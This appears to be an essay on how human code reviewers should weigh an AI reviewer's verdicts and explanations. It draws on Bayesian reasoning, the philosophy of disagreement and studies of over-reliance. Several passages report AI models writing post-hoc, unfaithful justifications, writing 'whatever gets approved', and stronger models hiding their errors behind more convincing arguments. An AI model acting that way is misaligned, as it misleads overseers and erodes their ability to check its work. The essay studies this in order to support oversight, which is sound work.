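The reviewer can fairly easily check whether the AI was tested on the kind of code she is reviewing, if its developer has published that information. Recurring errors are harder to spot. Suppose the AI's accuracy on some new kind of change has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the reviewer will stop deferring if she finds at least three errors in ten verdicts. She will miss the fall about 38% of the time. If accuracy is still 90%, she will stop deferring anyway about 7% of the time. She also needs ten cases in which somebody has established the truth by other means.

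It is even harder for the reviewer to know whether the AI considered her reasons. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly part of a long route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and left without answering. Bocheński did as he was told, without learning whether the instructor had considered his reasons. A reviewer who receives only a verdict from an AI is in much the same position. The system's records may show which files the AI received, but the AI may not have used them, and its account of what it used may not be faithful.

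Lange accepts that his standards are demanding and that few current systems meet them. A system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect when one of the conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a procedure for questioning odd results. His conditions are therefore probably more useful to a company deciding whether its reviewers should defer at all than to a reviewer deciding whether to accept a particular verdict.

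### When the reviewer's evidence drops out

The two views can be compared more exactly by asking where the reviewer's 40% came from. Suppose she began at even odds and then saw a clean test log, meaning that the change had passed its automated tests. If 60% of safe changes and 40% of unsafe ones have clean logs, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3, which gives her odds of 2:3. When the AI then flags the change as unsafe, the full calculation is

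posterior odds = prior odds × P(flag | unsafe) / P(flag | safe) × P(clean log | flag, unsafe) / P(clean log | flag, safe)

The middle fraction is 9, as before. The last fraction is how much the log changes the odds once she knows the verdict. If the log and the verdict are independent among unsafe changes, and also among safe ones, this fraction is still 2/3. The odds are then 1 × 9 × 2/3 = 6, or 6:1, which is a probability of 86%. If the verdict screens off the log, the log adds no further evidence, so the fraction is 1 and the odds are 9:1, or 90%.

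Weatherson (2010), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, concludes that a judgement doesn't always screen off the evidence behind it. The paper illustrates screening off with a voter who you know comes from either Alabama or Massachusetts. Learning that he comes from Massachusetts would make it more likely that he voted for Barack Obama. But if you already know that he is pro-choice, learning his state gives you almost no further evidence about his vote, because pro-choice voters in both states backed Obama at roughly the same rate, a little under two to one.

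Preemption is right exactly when the AI's judgement screens off everything the reviewer knows. The log then adds no evidence, so she reaches the same answer whether she sets it aside or weighs it. But what she knows includes how common unsafe changes are, and a bare verdict can't screen that off. In the earlier example where only 1 change in 100 was unsafe, about 8% of the flags were right, so a reviewer who took the system's 90% record as her credence that a flagged change was unsafe would have been far too confident.

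A company can find out whether screening off holds by looking through its old flags. Out of 1,000 changes, half of them unsafe, the AI flags 450 unsafe changes and 50 safe ones. Suppose 180 of the 450 correct flags were on changes with clean logs. The weight of a clean log then depends on how many of the 50 false alarms also had one:

| False alarms with a clean log | All flagged changes with a clean log | Share of these that are unsafe |
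|---|---|---|
| 40 | 220 | 82% |
| 30 | 210 | 86% |
| 20 | 200 | 90% |
| 10 | 190 | 95% |

If 30 of the false alarms had clean logs, the log is independent of the verdict, and if 20 did, the verdict screens off the log. The right answer can also fall outside the range from 86% to 90%. If 40 of the false alarms had clean logs, a clean log is a stronger reason to doubt a flag than it would be under independence. If only 10 did, a clean log makes the flag more credible, even though on its own it suggests that the change is safe. This could happen if the AI gives passing tests too much weight, so that it flags a change with a clean log only when it has found something serious.

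### Double counting

Suppose the AI read the log and gave it exactly the right weight. The verdict then already reflects the log, so a reviewer who multiplies the odds by 2/3 again counts it twice and ends up at 86% when she should be at 90%. She therefore needs to know how much weight the AI gave the log, as well as whether the AI read it. If the AI gave the log too little weight, she should lower her probability further, and if it gave the log too much, she should raise it.

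Jäger doubts that the double-counting objection succeeds. He argues that if the reviewer learns that the AI reached its verdict partly because of the log, she has learned something different from what she learned from the log itself, so it is hard to see why she can't count both. But a fact can differ from another and still add nothing to it, as with the voter's state and his view on abortion.

Dormandy's argument has a similar gap, at least as Jäger presents it. It concerns someone who already has a reason, r, for believing a claim, p, and then learns that an authority believes p too. Let e₁ be the evidence of someone who knows only what the authority believes, and e₂ the evidence of someone who also has r. Dormandy argues that

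Pr(p | e₂) > Pr(p | e₁)

provided that r and the authority's belief are consistent, logically independent, and don't make each other less likely. The voter's state and his view on abortion meet all three conditions, yet adding the state barely changes the probability. The inequality holds only if r still favours p once the authority's belief is known. That is probably common, particularly when the overseer is an expert herself, but these conditions don't guarantee it.

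The total evidence view is also impractical, because it requires numbers nobody has. If the reviewer looks for ten yes-or-no signs of danger, there are 1,024 possible combinations. To use them all properly, she would need to know how often the AI flags safe changes and how often it flags unsafe ones for each combination, which makes 2,048 rates. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, raises the same problem with a weather app that gives London a 30% chance of a hurricane on Thursday. To apply Bayes' rule to this report, you need prior probabilities for the hurricane and for the app reporting exactly 30%, and most people have neither. Roussos therefore defends adopting the expert's figure in many cases, even though this treats an imperfect expert as perfectly calibrated, but he concedes that this approach can't settle disagreements between experts. The reviewer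 could reasonably compromise by measuring the AI's flagging rates only for the one or two signs she sees most often, such as test logs, and assuming that the AI has accounted for the rest.

### "It must be unreliable, since it disagrees with me"

A reviewer who relies on her own reasons can also misuse them. Suppose she is sure that a change is safe, the AI flags it, and she concludes that the AI is unreliable. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a principle, Independence, that rules out this kind of reasoning. Under this principle, when you decide how much weight to give someone's opinion on a question, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own opinion on it. Otherwise, a layperson could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that they had all got the answer wrong.

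In a standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often in the past, but this time one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 should now think the two answers about equally likely, and she can't use her own result to break the tie.

Independence doesn't always require her to become less confident. Suppose she worked out the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and got $43 every time. Her friend seems to have been just as careful but gets $45. Christensen thinks she can stay confident. Two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd has probably happened. She knows that she wasn't joking or checking half-heartedly, but she can't be as sure about her friend. She could have reasoned this way before the bill arrived, so her reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being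 $43. In the same way, the reviewer may discount the AI's flag because she has tried the attack ten times without success and the AI has only read the code.

Thomas Kelly objects that this kind of principle makes people throw away good evidence. Two equally reliable people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20%, but one arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 50%, and it seems to make no difference that one of them reasoned well. Christensen replies that it does make a difference, because the person who started at 20% has responded correctly to misleading evidence (her colleague's opinion), while the person who started at 80% still hasn't corrected his original mistake.

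Christensen adds that a third person who read the evidence correctly and heard both opinions should end up below 50%, because one opinion supports her reading and the other opposes it. The person who reached 20% can't use her own opinion as a check on itself. So a second reviewer who reads the code, the first reviewer's opinion and the AI's verdict may be right to reach a different credence from the first reviewer's. But Christensen's reply leaves a problem for oversight, because a reviewer who has spotted one of the AI's errors may still have to become less confident that it is an error.

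Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the Independence principle is false. In his example, you have moved into a flat where someone called Adams used to live, and her post keeps arriving. A postal worker who sorts it believes that Adams still lives there. You may obviously dismiss this belief because you know that only you and your roommate live in the flat, but that is the reasoning behind your own belief, so Independence forbids you from using it. A defender could reply that you may still point out that you have more evidence than the postal worker. Lord finds this bizarre, and compares it to a referee who lets you say that you have more evidence but blows a whistle when you start to list it.

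Lord considers limiting the principle to people who share the same evidence, but thinks it would still be too strong. A philosophy lecturer marking a student's account of a passage can point to the sentence that proves the student wrong, even though both have read it. Limiting the principle further, to people who are also equally reliable, avoids the clear counterexamples. But the principle then doesn't explain why a layperson is wrong to dismiss experts, and it wouldn't apply to a reviewer facing an AI that is right more often than she is.

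Christensen admits in *Formulating Independence* that the principle is hard to state. His later version lets people use facts about their reasoning, as long as they don't assume the reasoning is correct. If your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them and the bill has three 7s, you can take that into account. He also describes Alicia, who is 99% confident of a conclusion when she learns that someone has slipped her a drug. When she took it in the past, 30% of her highly confident conclusions were wrong, so she treats her confidence like a reading from an instrument with that error rate and lowers it to about 70%.

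This version can probably also handle the flat example, because people are nearly always right about who lives in their own home, and someone who has seen only the envelopes is right less often. Lord would reply that this gets the right answer for the wrong reason, which may be a fair philosophical complaint. Christensen's approach is more useful for oversight, though, because a company can measure how often its reviewers are right when they have a given kind of evidence, but it can't assume that a reviewer's reasoning is correct in the case under dispute.

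When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the disagreement is some evidence against the AI, but how much depends on her record, not on how sure she feels. Suppose she is 99% sure that a change is safe, and the AI flags it. Before the flag, she thought there was a 5% chance that the AI had broken down and was flagging half of all changes at random. Suppose also that her errors are independent of the AI's. If she takes her 99% at face value, the flag raises the chance of a breakdown to 20%, and she should still be 93% sure that the change is safe. But if her record shows that she is right only 85% of the time when she feels this sure, she should start from 85%. The flag then raises the chance of a breakdown to only 11%, and the chance that the change is unsafe is 56%.

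In *Evidence*, Dorst reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Independence. Suppose you and an equally able colleague look at the same two spoons and disagree about which is longer. If you were certain that you had judged the evidence correctly, you could infer that your colleague had misjudged it and ignore her opinion. Dorst argues that since you shouldn't ignore her, you shouldn't be certain. Philosophers still dispute whether evidence that you are fallible should change your beliefs about the original question. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that if it should, you probably have to move your view toward that of an equally reliable person who disagrees with you.

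Repeated disagreements don't show who is at fault either. The reviewer and the AI in the earlier table disagreed on 30% of changes. If that figure rose to 50%, at least one of them would probably be doing worse than before, but it could easily be the reviewer. To find out, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute, which the AI's explanation can help her find. Suppose the explanation is that nothing cleans the file name. If she finds the cleaning step in a function she hadn't read before, she has a reason, independent of her earlier belief that the change was safe, to trust the AI's verdict less.

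## Counting an explanation only as far as it can be checked

After the AI returns "unsafe", the reviewer's odds that the change is unsafe are 6:1. The AI explains that nothing removes the "go up one folder" characters from the file name the user typed, and she finds this convincing. If an explanation counts only as far as she can check it, being convinced should change her odds very little, because a capable system might have convinced her even if its verdict were wrong.

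Suppose the AI's explanations convince her in 80% of the cases where an "unsafe" verdict is right and in 60% of the cases where it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of being convinced is 0.8 / 0.6, or 4/3, so her odds that the verdict is right rise from 6:1 to 8:1, or from 86% to 89%. Checking a claim can change her odds much more. Suppose she checks the claim that nothing cleans the file name, and that claims like this pass in 80% of the cases where the verdict is right and 10% of the cases where it is wrong. If the claim passes, the ratio is 8 and her odds rise to 48:1, or 98%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9 and her odds fall to about 1.3:1, or 57%.

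At odds of 6:1, 600 of every 700 "unsafe" verdicts are right:

| What happens | Right verdicts (of 600) | Wrong verdicts (of 100) | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation convinces her | 480 | 60 | 89% |
| It doesn't convince her | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| The claim passes her check | 480 | 10 | 98% |
| The claim fails her check | 120 | 90 | 57% |

Reading and checking do equally well on the right verdicts and differ only on the wrong ones, of which 60 get past her reading and 10 get past her check. An AI can therefore become more persuasive while its explanations become less informative. If a new version convinces her in 96% of right cases and 90% of wrong ones, being convinced raises her odds that the verdict is right only from 6:1 to 6.4:1.

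Some easy checks are hardly worth making. One example is checking that the code uses the typed file name, since most upload code does, whether or not it is safe. If that claim is true in 99% of right cases and 90% of wrong ones, confirming it raises her confidence from 86% to 87%. She could confirm ten claims like this and still have to take the one that matters on trust.

### Arguments chosen for their conclusion

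Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. He may say only true things, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If there are enough such signs, and the buyer raises her credence each time he mentions one, he can make her believe almost anything. Yudkowsky argues that she should update on the fact that a speaker who selects evidence this way mentioned the stamp, rather than on the stamp alone.

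His coin example shows how much the choice matters. A coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. If he chose those three flips before looking, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, which brings them to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. If he reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.

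A reviewer can often find out how the AI chose what to tell her, because someone at the company wrote its instructions. If the instructions told the AI to assess the change, three security problems in its reply may be strong evidence against the change. They are weaker evidence if the instructions told it to list three security problems, because it will probably find three things to say about nearly any change.

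In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts the clever arguer, whose conclusion depends on which owner paid him more, with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes first and bases his conclusion on what he finds. An AI reviewer can resemble both. Its verdict is right nine times in ten, so the verdict depends on the code. But if the reviewer writes its explanation afterwards, to support whatever verdict it has reached, it will write one for the wrong verdicts too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set up such a case in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They told a language model to justify every answer, including the false ones, and people who read its explanations caught fewer of the errors than people who read the source article.

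In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky adds that the buyer also learns something when the arguer stops. Her confidence in his conclusion should rise as he talks, because each new point rules out the possibility that he had nothing more to offer. It should drop sharply when he says "therefore", because he has run out of points. This works less well with a language model, which can usually produce another consideration whenever asked. The reviewer can recover some of the information by asking the AI for the most serious problem with the change. If the worst problem it names is a confusing variable name, the change probably has no major flaw.

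She could also ask another system to argue that the change is safe. Courts work on this principle, and Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question really has two sides. He also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as one-sided. Someone who already holds a view probably knows the best points in its favour, so she can't assume that the other side is hiding many more. If the reviewer leaned towards "safe" and then confirms that nothing cleans the file name, she can't dismiss the problem on the grounds that the AI was looking for faults.

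### When being convinced is no evidence at all

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should believe the professors of archaeology. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change his odds that an argument is true.

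The reviewer can set aside the AI's explanation and still be moved by its verdict. Her odds then stay at 6:1, where the verdict put them, rather than returning to the 2:3 she began with. Alexander does much the same when he ignores the arguments about ancient history and accepts the professors' conclusions.

She could use his method to test whether she is in the same position. The company would choose fifty old changes whose safety it has since established, and have the AI write two explanations for each, one of why it is safe and one of why it is unsafe. If she finds both convincing for most of the fifty, her being convinced is almost no evidence that an explanation is correct. Alexander would not expect this result for everyone. He says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. A professional code reviewer should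 do better, unless the AI has become more skilled at making a case than she is at judging one.

Refusing to follow arguments also has drawbacks, as Alexander admits. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The running example shows the drawback. Suppose the change repairs a fault that has taken the website down, so holding back a safe change would be nine times as bad as releasing an unsafe one. The reviewer should then block the change only if she is more than 90% sure it is unsafe. The verdict alone makes her 86% sure, so if 700 changes of this kind were flagged, she would release them all, including the 600 unsafe ones. Being convinced by the explanations would not help, because it would make her only 89% sure. If she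 checked the main claim each time, she would block 480 of the unsafe changes and 10 safe ones.

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects to treating selected arguments as worthless. Making a convincing case is hard, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't do it. A convincing argument is therefore usually more likely if the claim is true. dkl9 adds that anyone who can easily be convinced of false things is being convinced by the wrong features of an argument. This is a fair correction, and it fits the figures above, where being convinced is worth 4/3 and not 1. But it depends on the arguer's having ordinary resources. A language model can draft twenty explanations in the time the reviewer takes to read one, and it may have had a great deal of training in producing text that people approve of.

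### What a novice can go on

A good argument can also be evidence about the person making it. In *Experts*, Goldman asks how a novice who hears two experts disagree could be justified in trusting one more than the other. The novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion, but he may have his own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including formal qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best source.

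When an explanation goes beyond what an overseer can assess, she is a novice, and agreement among several AI systems should count for her only if it is at least partly independent. Otherwise it adds nothing, just as a follower's agreement with his guru adds nothing. Goldman thinks a judge can be independent by reaching the conclusion along a separate route, or by listening to the first judge's reasons, looking for objections the first judge never considered, and finding that they fail. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume experts are independent until we learn otherwise, but Goldman disagreed because people in one field so often take their ideas from the same third party. There is at least as much reason to doubt the independence of AI systems that learned from much the same text. A second AI therefore adds much more by attacking a test copy of the website than by reading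 the first one's explanation and endorsing it.

Interests matter too, and they are often easier to discover than competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A firm that sells both an AI that writes code and an AI that reviews it has a similar interest in the verdict "safe". This kind of evidence helps the reviewer decide how far to trust the verdict before she starts checking, and she based her figure of 6:1 on it, but it doesn't show whether a particular file name is dangerous.

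### What checking costs

Reviewers may not check an AI's explanation even when they know that checking it is worth more than reading it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is usually a choice rather than a fixed cognitive limitation. People can do a task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, and they weigh the effort of each against what they stand to gain. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, estimating the calories in a photographed meal is no harder than judging an AI's estimates for each ingredient.

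They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route, because following a line is much easier than searching a maze of that size. When written directions ("left, left, up") replaced the line, people accepted more wrong answers, about as many as with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

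The reviewer faces the same trade-off. In the example where the website is down, if releasing one unsafe change does 1 unit of harm and holding back one safe repair does 9, releasing all 700 flagged changes does 600 units of harm. Checking the main claim each time reduces this to 210, from 120 unsafe releases and 10 repairs held back. Each check prevents about 0.56 units of harm on average, so she should check as long as the burden of checking is less than that. For an ordinary change, where an unsafe release is fifty times as bad as a delay, she would withhold approval at a 57% chance that the change is unsafe, just as she would at 98%. The check would then not change her decision, although the programmer would still need to know what to fix.

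Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computational problem. It may take a computer exponentially long to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. They also reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments to see when a person with an AI did better than either alone. Explanations allowed verification in only five, and in all five the pair did better than either alone. The pair also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three cases people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

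The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and that judgement is hard to make without being influenced by the results. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree. Most of the explanations they surveyed showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, such as the words that led it to call a review fake. Someone who sees those words highlighted learns something about the AI but still can't tell whether the review is fake.

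An AI reviewer could give the equivalent of a highlighted path. If it supplied a file name that carries out the attack, the human reviewer could skip the afternoon of reading, type the name into a test copy of the website and see within a minute whether a file appeared outside the upload folder. A successful attack would be far stronger evidence than the ratio of 8 used above, because it can hardly succeed against a change that is safe in this respect. A failed attack would prove much less, because some other file name might still work. Fok and Weld note that, similarly, an illegal path through a maze doesn't show that no legal path exists.

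This also means it is usually easier to verify that a change is unsafe than that it is safe. One working attack is enough to show that it is unsafe, but no single test can show that every attack fails.

### What later work found

Later experiments support the emphasis on checking but make the role of difficulty less clear. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, which looks like the opposite of the maze result. The two are probably compatible. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, even in a maze too large to solve, but a person who doesn't know what a feature should imply can't use it to catch a mistake. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how hard the answer is to check, which can differ greatly from how hard it is to find.

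References don't remove the effort of checking either. *VArify* (2026) warns that explanations and citations may require a lot of reading, and cites a study in which even specialists trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less over-reliance, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

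Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well an AI's justifications expose its errors. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without seeing the justification. They then show raters the justifications and average the raters' accuracy over the four groups, weighting each group equally. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but scores only 50% on this measure.

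The main finding is evidence against the hope that better AI will be easier to oversee. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, and the loss was concentrated in the wrong answers. Training one small model on people's preferences had a similar effect. Before the training, justifications led raters to reject 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they would otherwise have accepted, and afterwards 60%. The raters were AI models, but a small study with 19 students found that they agreed moderately well with people. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without justifications and 81% with them.

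This weakens dkl9's argument in the cases where an overseer most needs it. If stronger models justify their mistakes more convincingly, then with each generation a convincing justification becomes weaker evidence for a verdict, even as the verdicts become more reliable.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the justifications. Rewriting them in simpler or more orderly language made errors in grade-school arithmetic harder to spot, and had small and mixed effects elsewhere. Adding doubtful phrasing to the models' least confident answers hardly helped, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Adding information from outside the justification worked better. For mathematics, they compared each answer with several alternatives and marked where the answers disagreed, which raised the score by 2 to 8 points. For factual questions, they had a stronger model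 check each claim, which raised it by 3 to 9 points. A company that wants its reviewers to catch more errors should therefore probably put less effort into making explanations readable and more into supplying tests, conflicting reviews and other material that the AI's explanation leaves out.

Companies may also hand the checking to another AI, but that AI must then decide how far to trust the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with code much like the reviewer's. Liu and Gao gave AI auditors pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a code-analysis program, some of which they had falsified. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, some models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than when they saw true notes about the same operations. Accuracy never fell significantly when a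 note falsely stated that a check was missing, because the auditors looked for the check and found it.

If human reviewers behave similarly, they will scrutinise explanations that a change is unsafe but readily accept explanations that it is safe. For security, claims of safety need more scrutiny, because a false one lets a flaw through. Telling the AI auditors to be careful did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the auditor which notes had failed raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For another model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

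### Stating what would reverse the conclusion

An explanation is easier to test if it includes the condition under which the AI would have decided otherwise. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes requiring this for every important choice that people delegate to an AI, because an AI may learn to write whatever gets approved. A manager who reads "I kept the newer version" can't tell whether this is a true account or a phrase that prevents questions. If the AI adds that the older version still used a part of the system that no longer exists, the manager can check that claim.

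In the running example, the AI might add, "This change would be safe if some function on the route removed the folder characters." The reviewer can use that sentence to decide which claim to check first, and also to test the AI. She can add such a function to a copy of the change and submit the copy as a new case. If the verdict becomes "safe", the AI was sensitive to the reason it gave. She can then restore the original code and change the programmer's note from "quick fix" to "careful rewrite". If that changes the verdict, the AI was relying on something it didn't mention.

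In Lumbroso's full version of the test, a second reader sees only the AI's written record and predicts which alterations will change the decision. Someone then runs the same model afresh on the original task, with and without each alteration, and compares the results with the predictions. The model doesn't see its earlier record, so it can't simply stay consistent with what it wrote. A failed prediction needs investigation but doesn't prove that the record was false, because the AI might still call the altered change "unsafe" after finding a different flaw, and its answers may vary from run to run.

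Lumbroso has not yet run the test, so nobody knows how well such records predict what models do. An early finding is discouraging. Lumbroso examined ten reversal conditions written in real use and found that all ten included the consequences of a wrong decision, but none included a way to tell that the decision was wrong. A condition such as "If this is a mistake, we lose a week" gives a reviewer nothing to test. The proposal still has a great advantage over similar rules for people, because a company can put an altered case to the same AI as often as it likes, whereas a judge asked to sentence the same defendant again would remember the first time.

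### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Fok and Weld think faithfulness, the match between the stated reasons and what really led to the answer, is largely irrelevant to deciding a single case. If the highlighted path leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. Similarly, a file name that breaks into the upload page proves the flaw is real, even if the AI flagged the change because of the programmer's note.

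This is right about explanations that pass a check, but faithfulness makes a considerable difference when they fail. Suppose the AI composes its reasons after reaching its verdict, so that even right verdicts often come with a false claim. The claim now passes in only 50% of right cases, and still in 10% of wrong ones. A pass raises the odds that the verdict is right to 30:1, or 97%, almost as high as before. But a failure lowers them only to 3.3:1, or 77%, instead of 57%, because the verdict may never have rested on the false claim. Before the reviewer treats a false step in the explanation as strong evidence against the verdict, she needs to know whether the AI's stated reasons are usually its real ones.

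The measurements give the reviewer only rough guidance. Work from 2026 gives a more favourable picture of some explanations than the planted-answer tests of early 2025. Zhu and colleagues cite a study led by Harry Mayne, which found that leading models' explanations of themselves help predict what they will do, and that the models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that outsiders lack. But Zhu and colleagues add that this self-knowledge doesn't produce justifications that people can verify. A model's explanations can therefore help the reviewer predict its behaviour fairly well without helping her check whether the model is right.

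Faithfulness also matters more when the reviewer is judging the system and not just one change. An AI that flags upload code because of a programmer's note may have done well so far because careless programmers write careless notes. It would do worse once they learned to write better ones, and an unfaithful explanation would hide its reliance on the notes.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

A formal proof is the most checkable kind of explanation. The author writes every definition and step in a language a computer can read, such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds, or whether the author had decided on the conclusion in advance.

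In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT requires exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions with three terms each. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Experts could therefore have good reason to believe the result before they understood why it was true, though understanding was still valuable and the simpler proofs helped with it.

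The main weakness is that the formal statement may not mean what people take it to mean. Suppose an expert begins at 100 to 1 against a surprising result, and the program would accept a complete proof of practically any true result. If it would accept a proof of a false result only one time in a million, her odds should rise to 10,000 to 1 in favour once it accepts the proof. But suppose that for one false result in a thousand, somebody has mistakenly written a formal statement that is provable even though the intended claim is false. Her odds should then rise only to about 10 to 1 in favour, however reliable the program is.

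For a result about 3-SAT, the statement has to define the problem, the computer and what counts as a single step. If the definition allowed arithmetic on numbers of any length in one step, the theorem would be far too easy to prove, because each step could do an enormous amount of work. The proof would be valid, but the theorem wouldn't refute the hypothesis. Before believing the result, an expert can let a machine check the proof, but someone has to read the definitions. This is practical because they are usually far shorter than the proof.

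The same technique could give the software reviewer a certificate for the verdict "safe", which a list of tests can't provide. The AI might prove that every file name a user can type leads to a storage location inside the upload folder. Instead of reading each function that the name passes through, she would have to read the theorem, make sure that it describes the code the company will run, and ask whether it covers everything she means by "safe". A proof about file names, for example, would not rule out an upload large enough to fill the disk.

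## Whether explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones

All three views depend on whether explanations convince people more often when an AI is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by giving people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, with or without explanations, and recording which ones they accept. The acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong answers is a simple measure of how well people discriminate between the two. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 100 points.

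Overall accuracy doesn't measure how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, because it can rise when they just agree with the AI more often. Suppose an AI's verdicts on changes are right 90% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. She reaches the right answer on 78% of changes. Explanations then make her more inclined to agree, so she accepts 90% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 86%, but her discrimination (the gap between the two acceptance rates) is still 40 points, and she catches 50% of the wrong verdicts instead of 60%.

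### Lay people and physicians judging skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about exactly 10 of them. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, a few similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by a language model, GPT-4V. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points, compared with people's unaided judgements:

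| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how strongly they made people agree. Written explanations raised agreement with right answers by 4.8 points more than the bare answer did, and agreement with wrong answers by 6.5 points more. The extra harm on wrong answers was narrowly statistically significant (p = .035). Overall accuracy still rose most with written explanations, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare answer, because the AI was right about 10 images in 12.

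*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. Xu repeats the figures of about 13 and 21 points in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI.

The explanations were probably less informative because GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis chosen by a separate image classifier, listing only the criteria it was certain of. This put it in the position of Yudkowsky's "clever arguer", who argues for a conclusion fixed in advance. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described features that weren't there but often relied on ambiguous ones. When the AI was right, lay people also gained more from written explanations that dermatologists rated as poor than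 from heat maps or sets of similar images with poor ratings.

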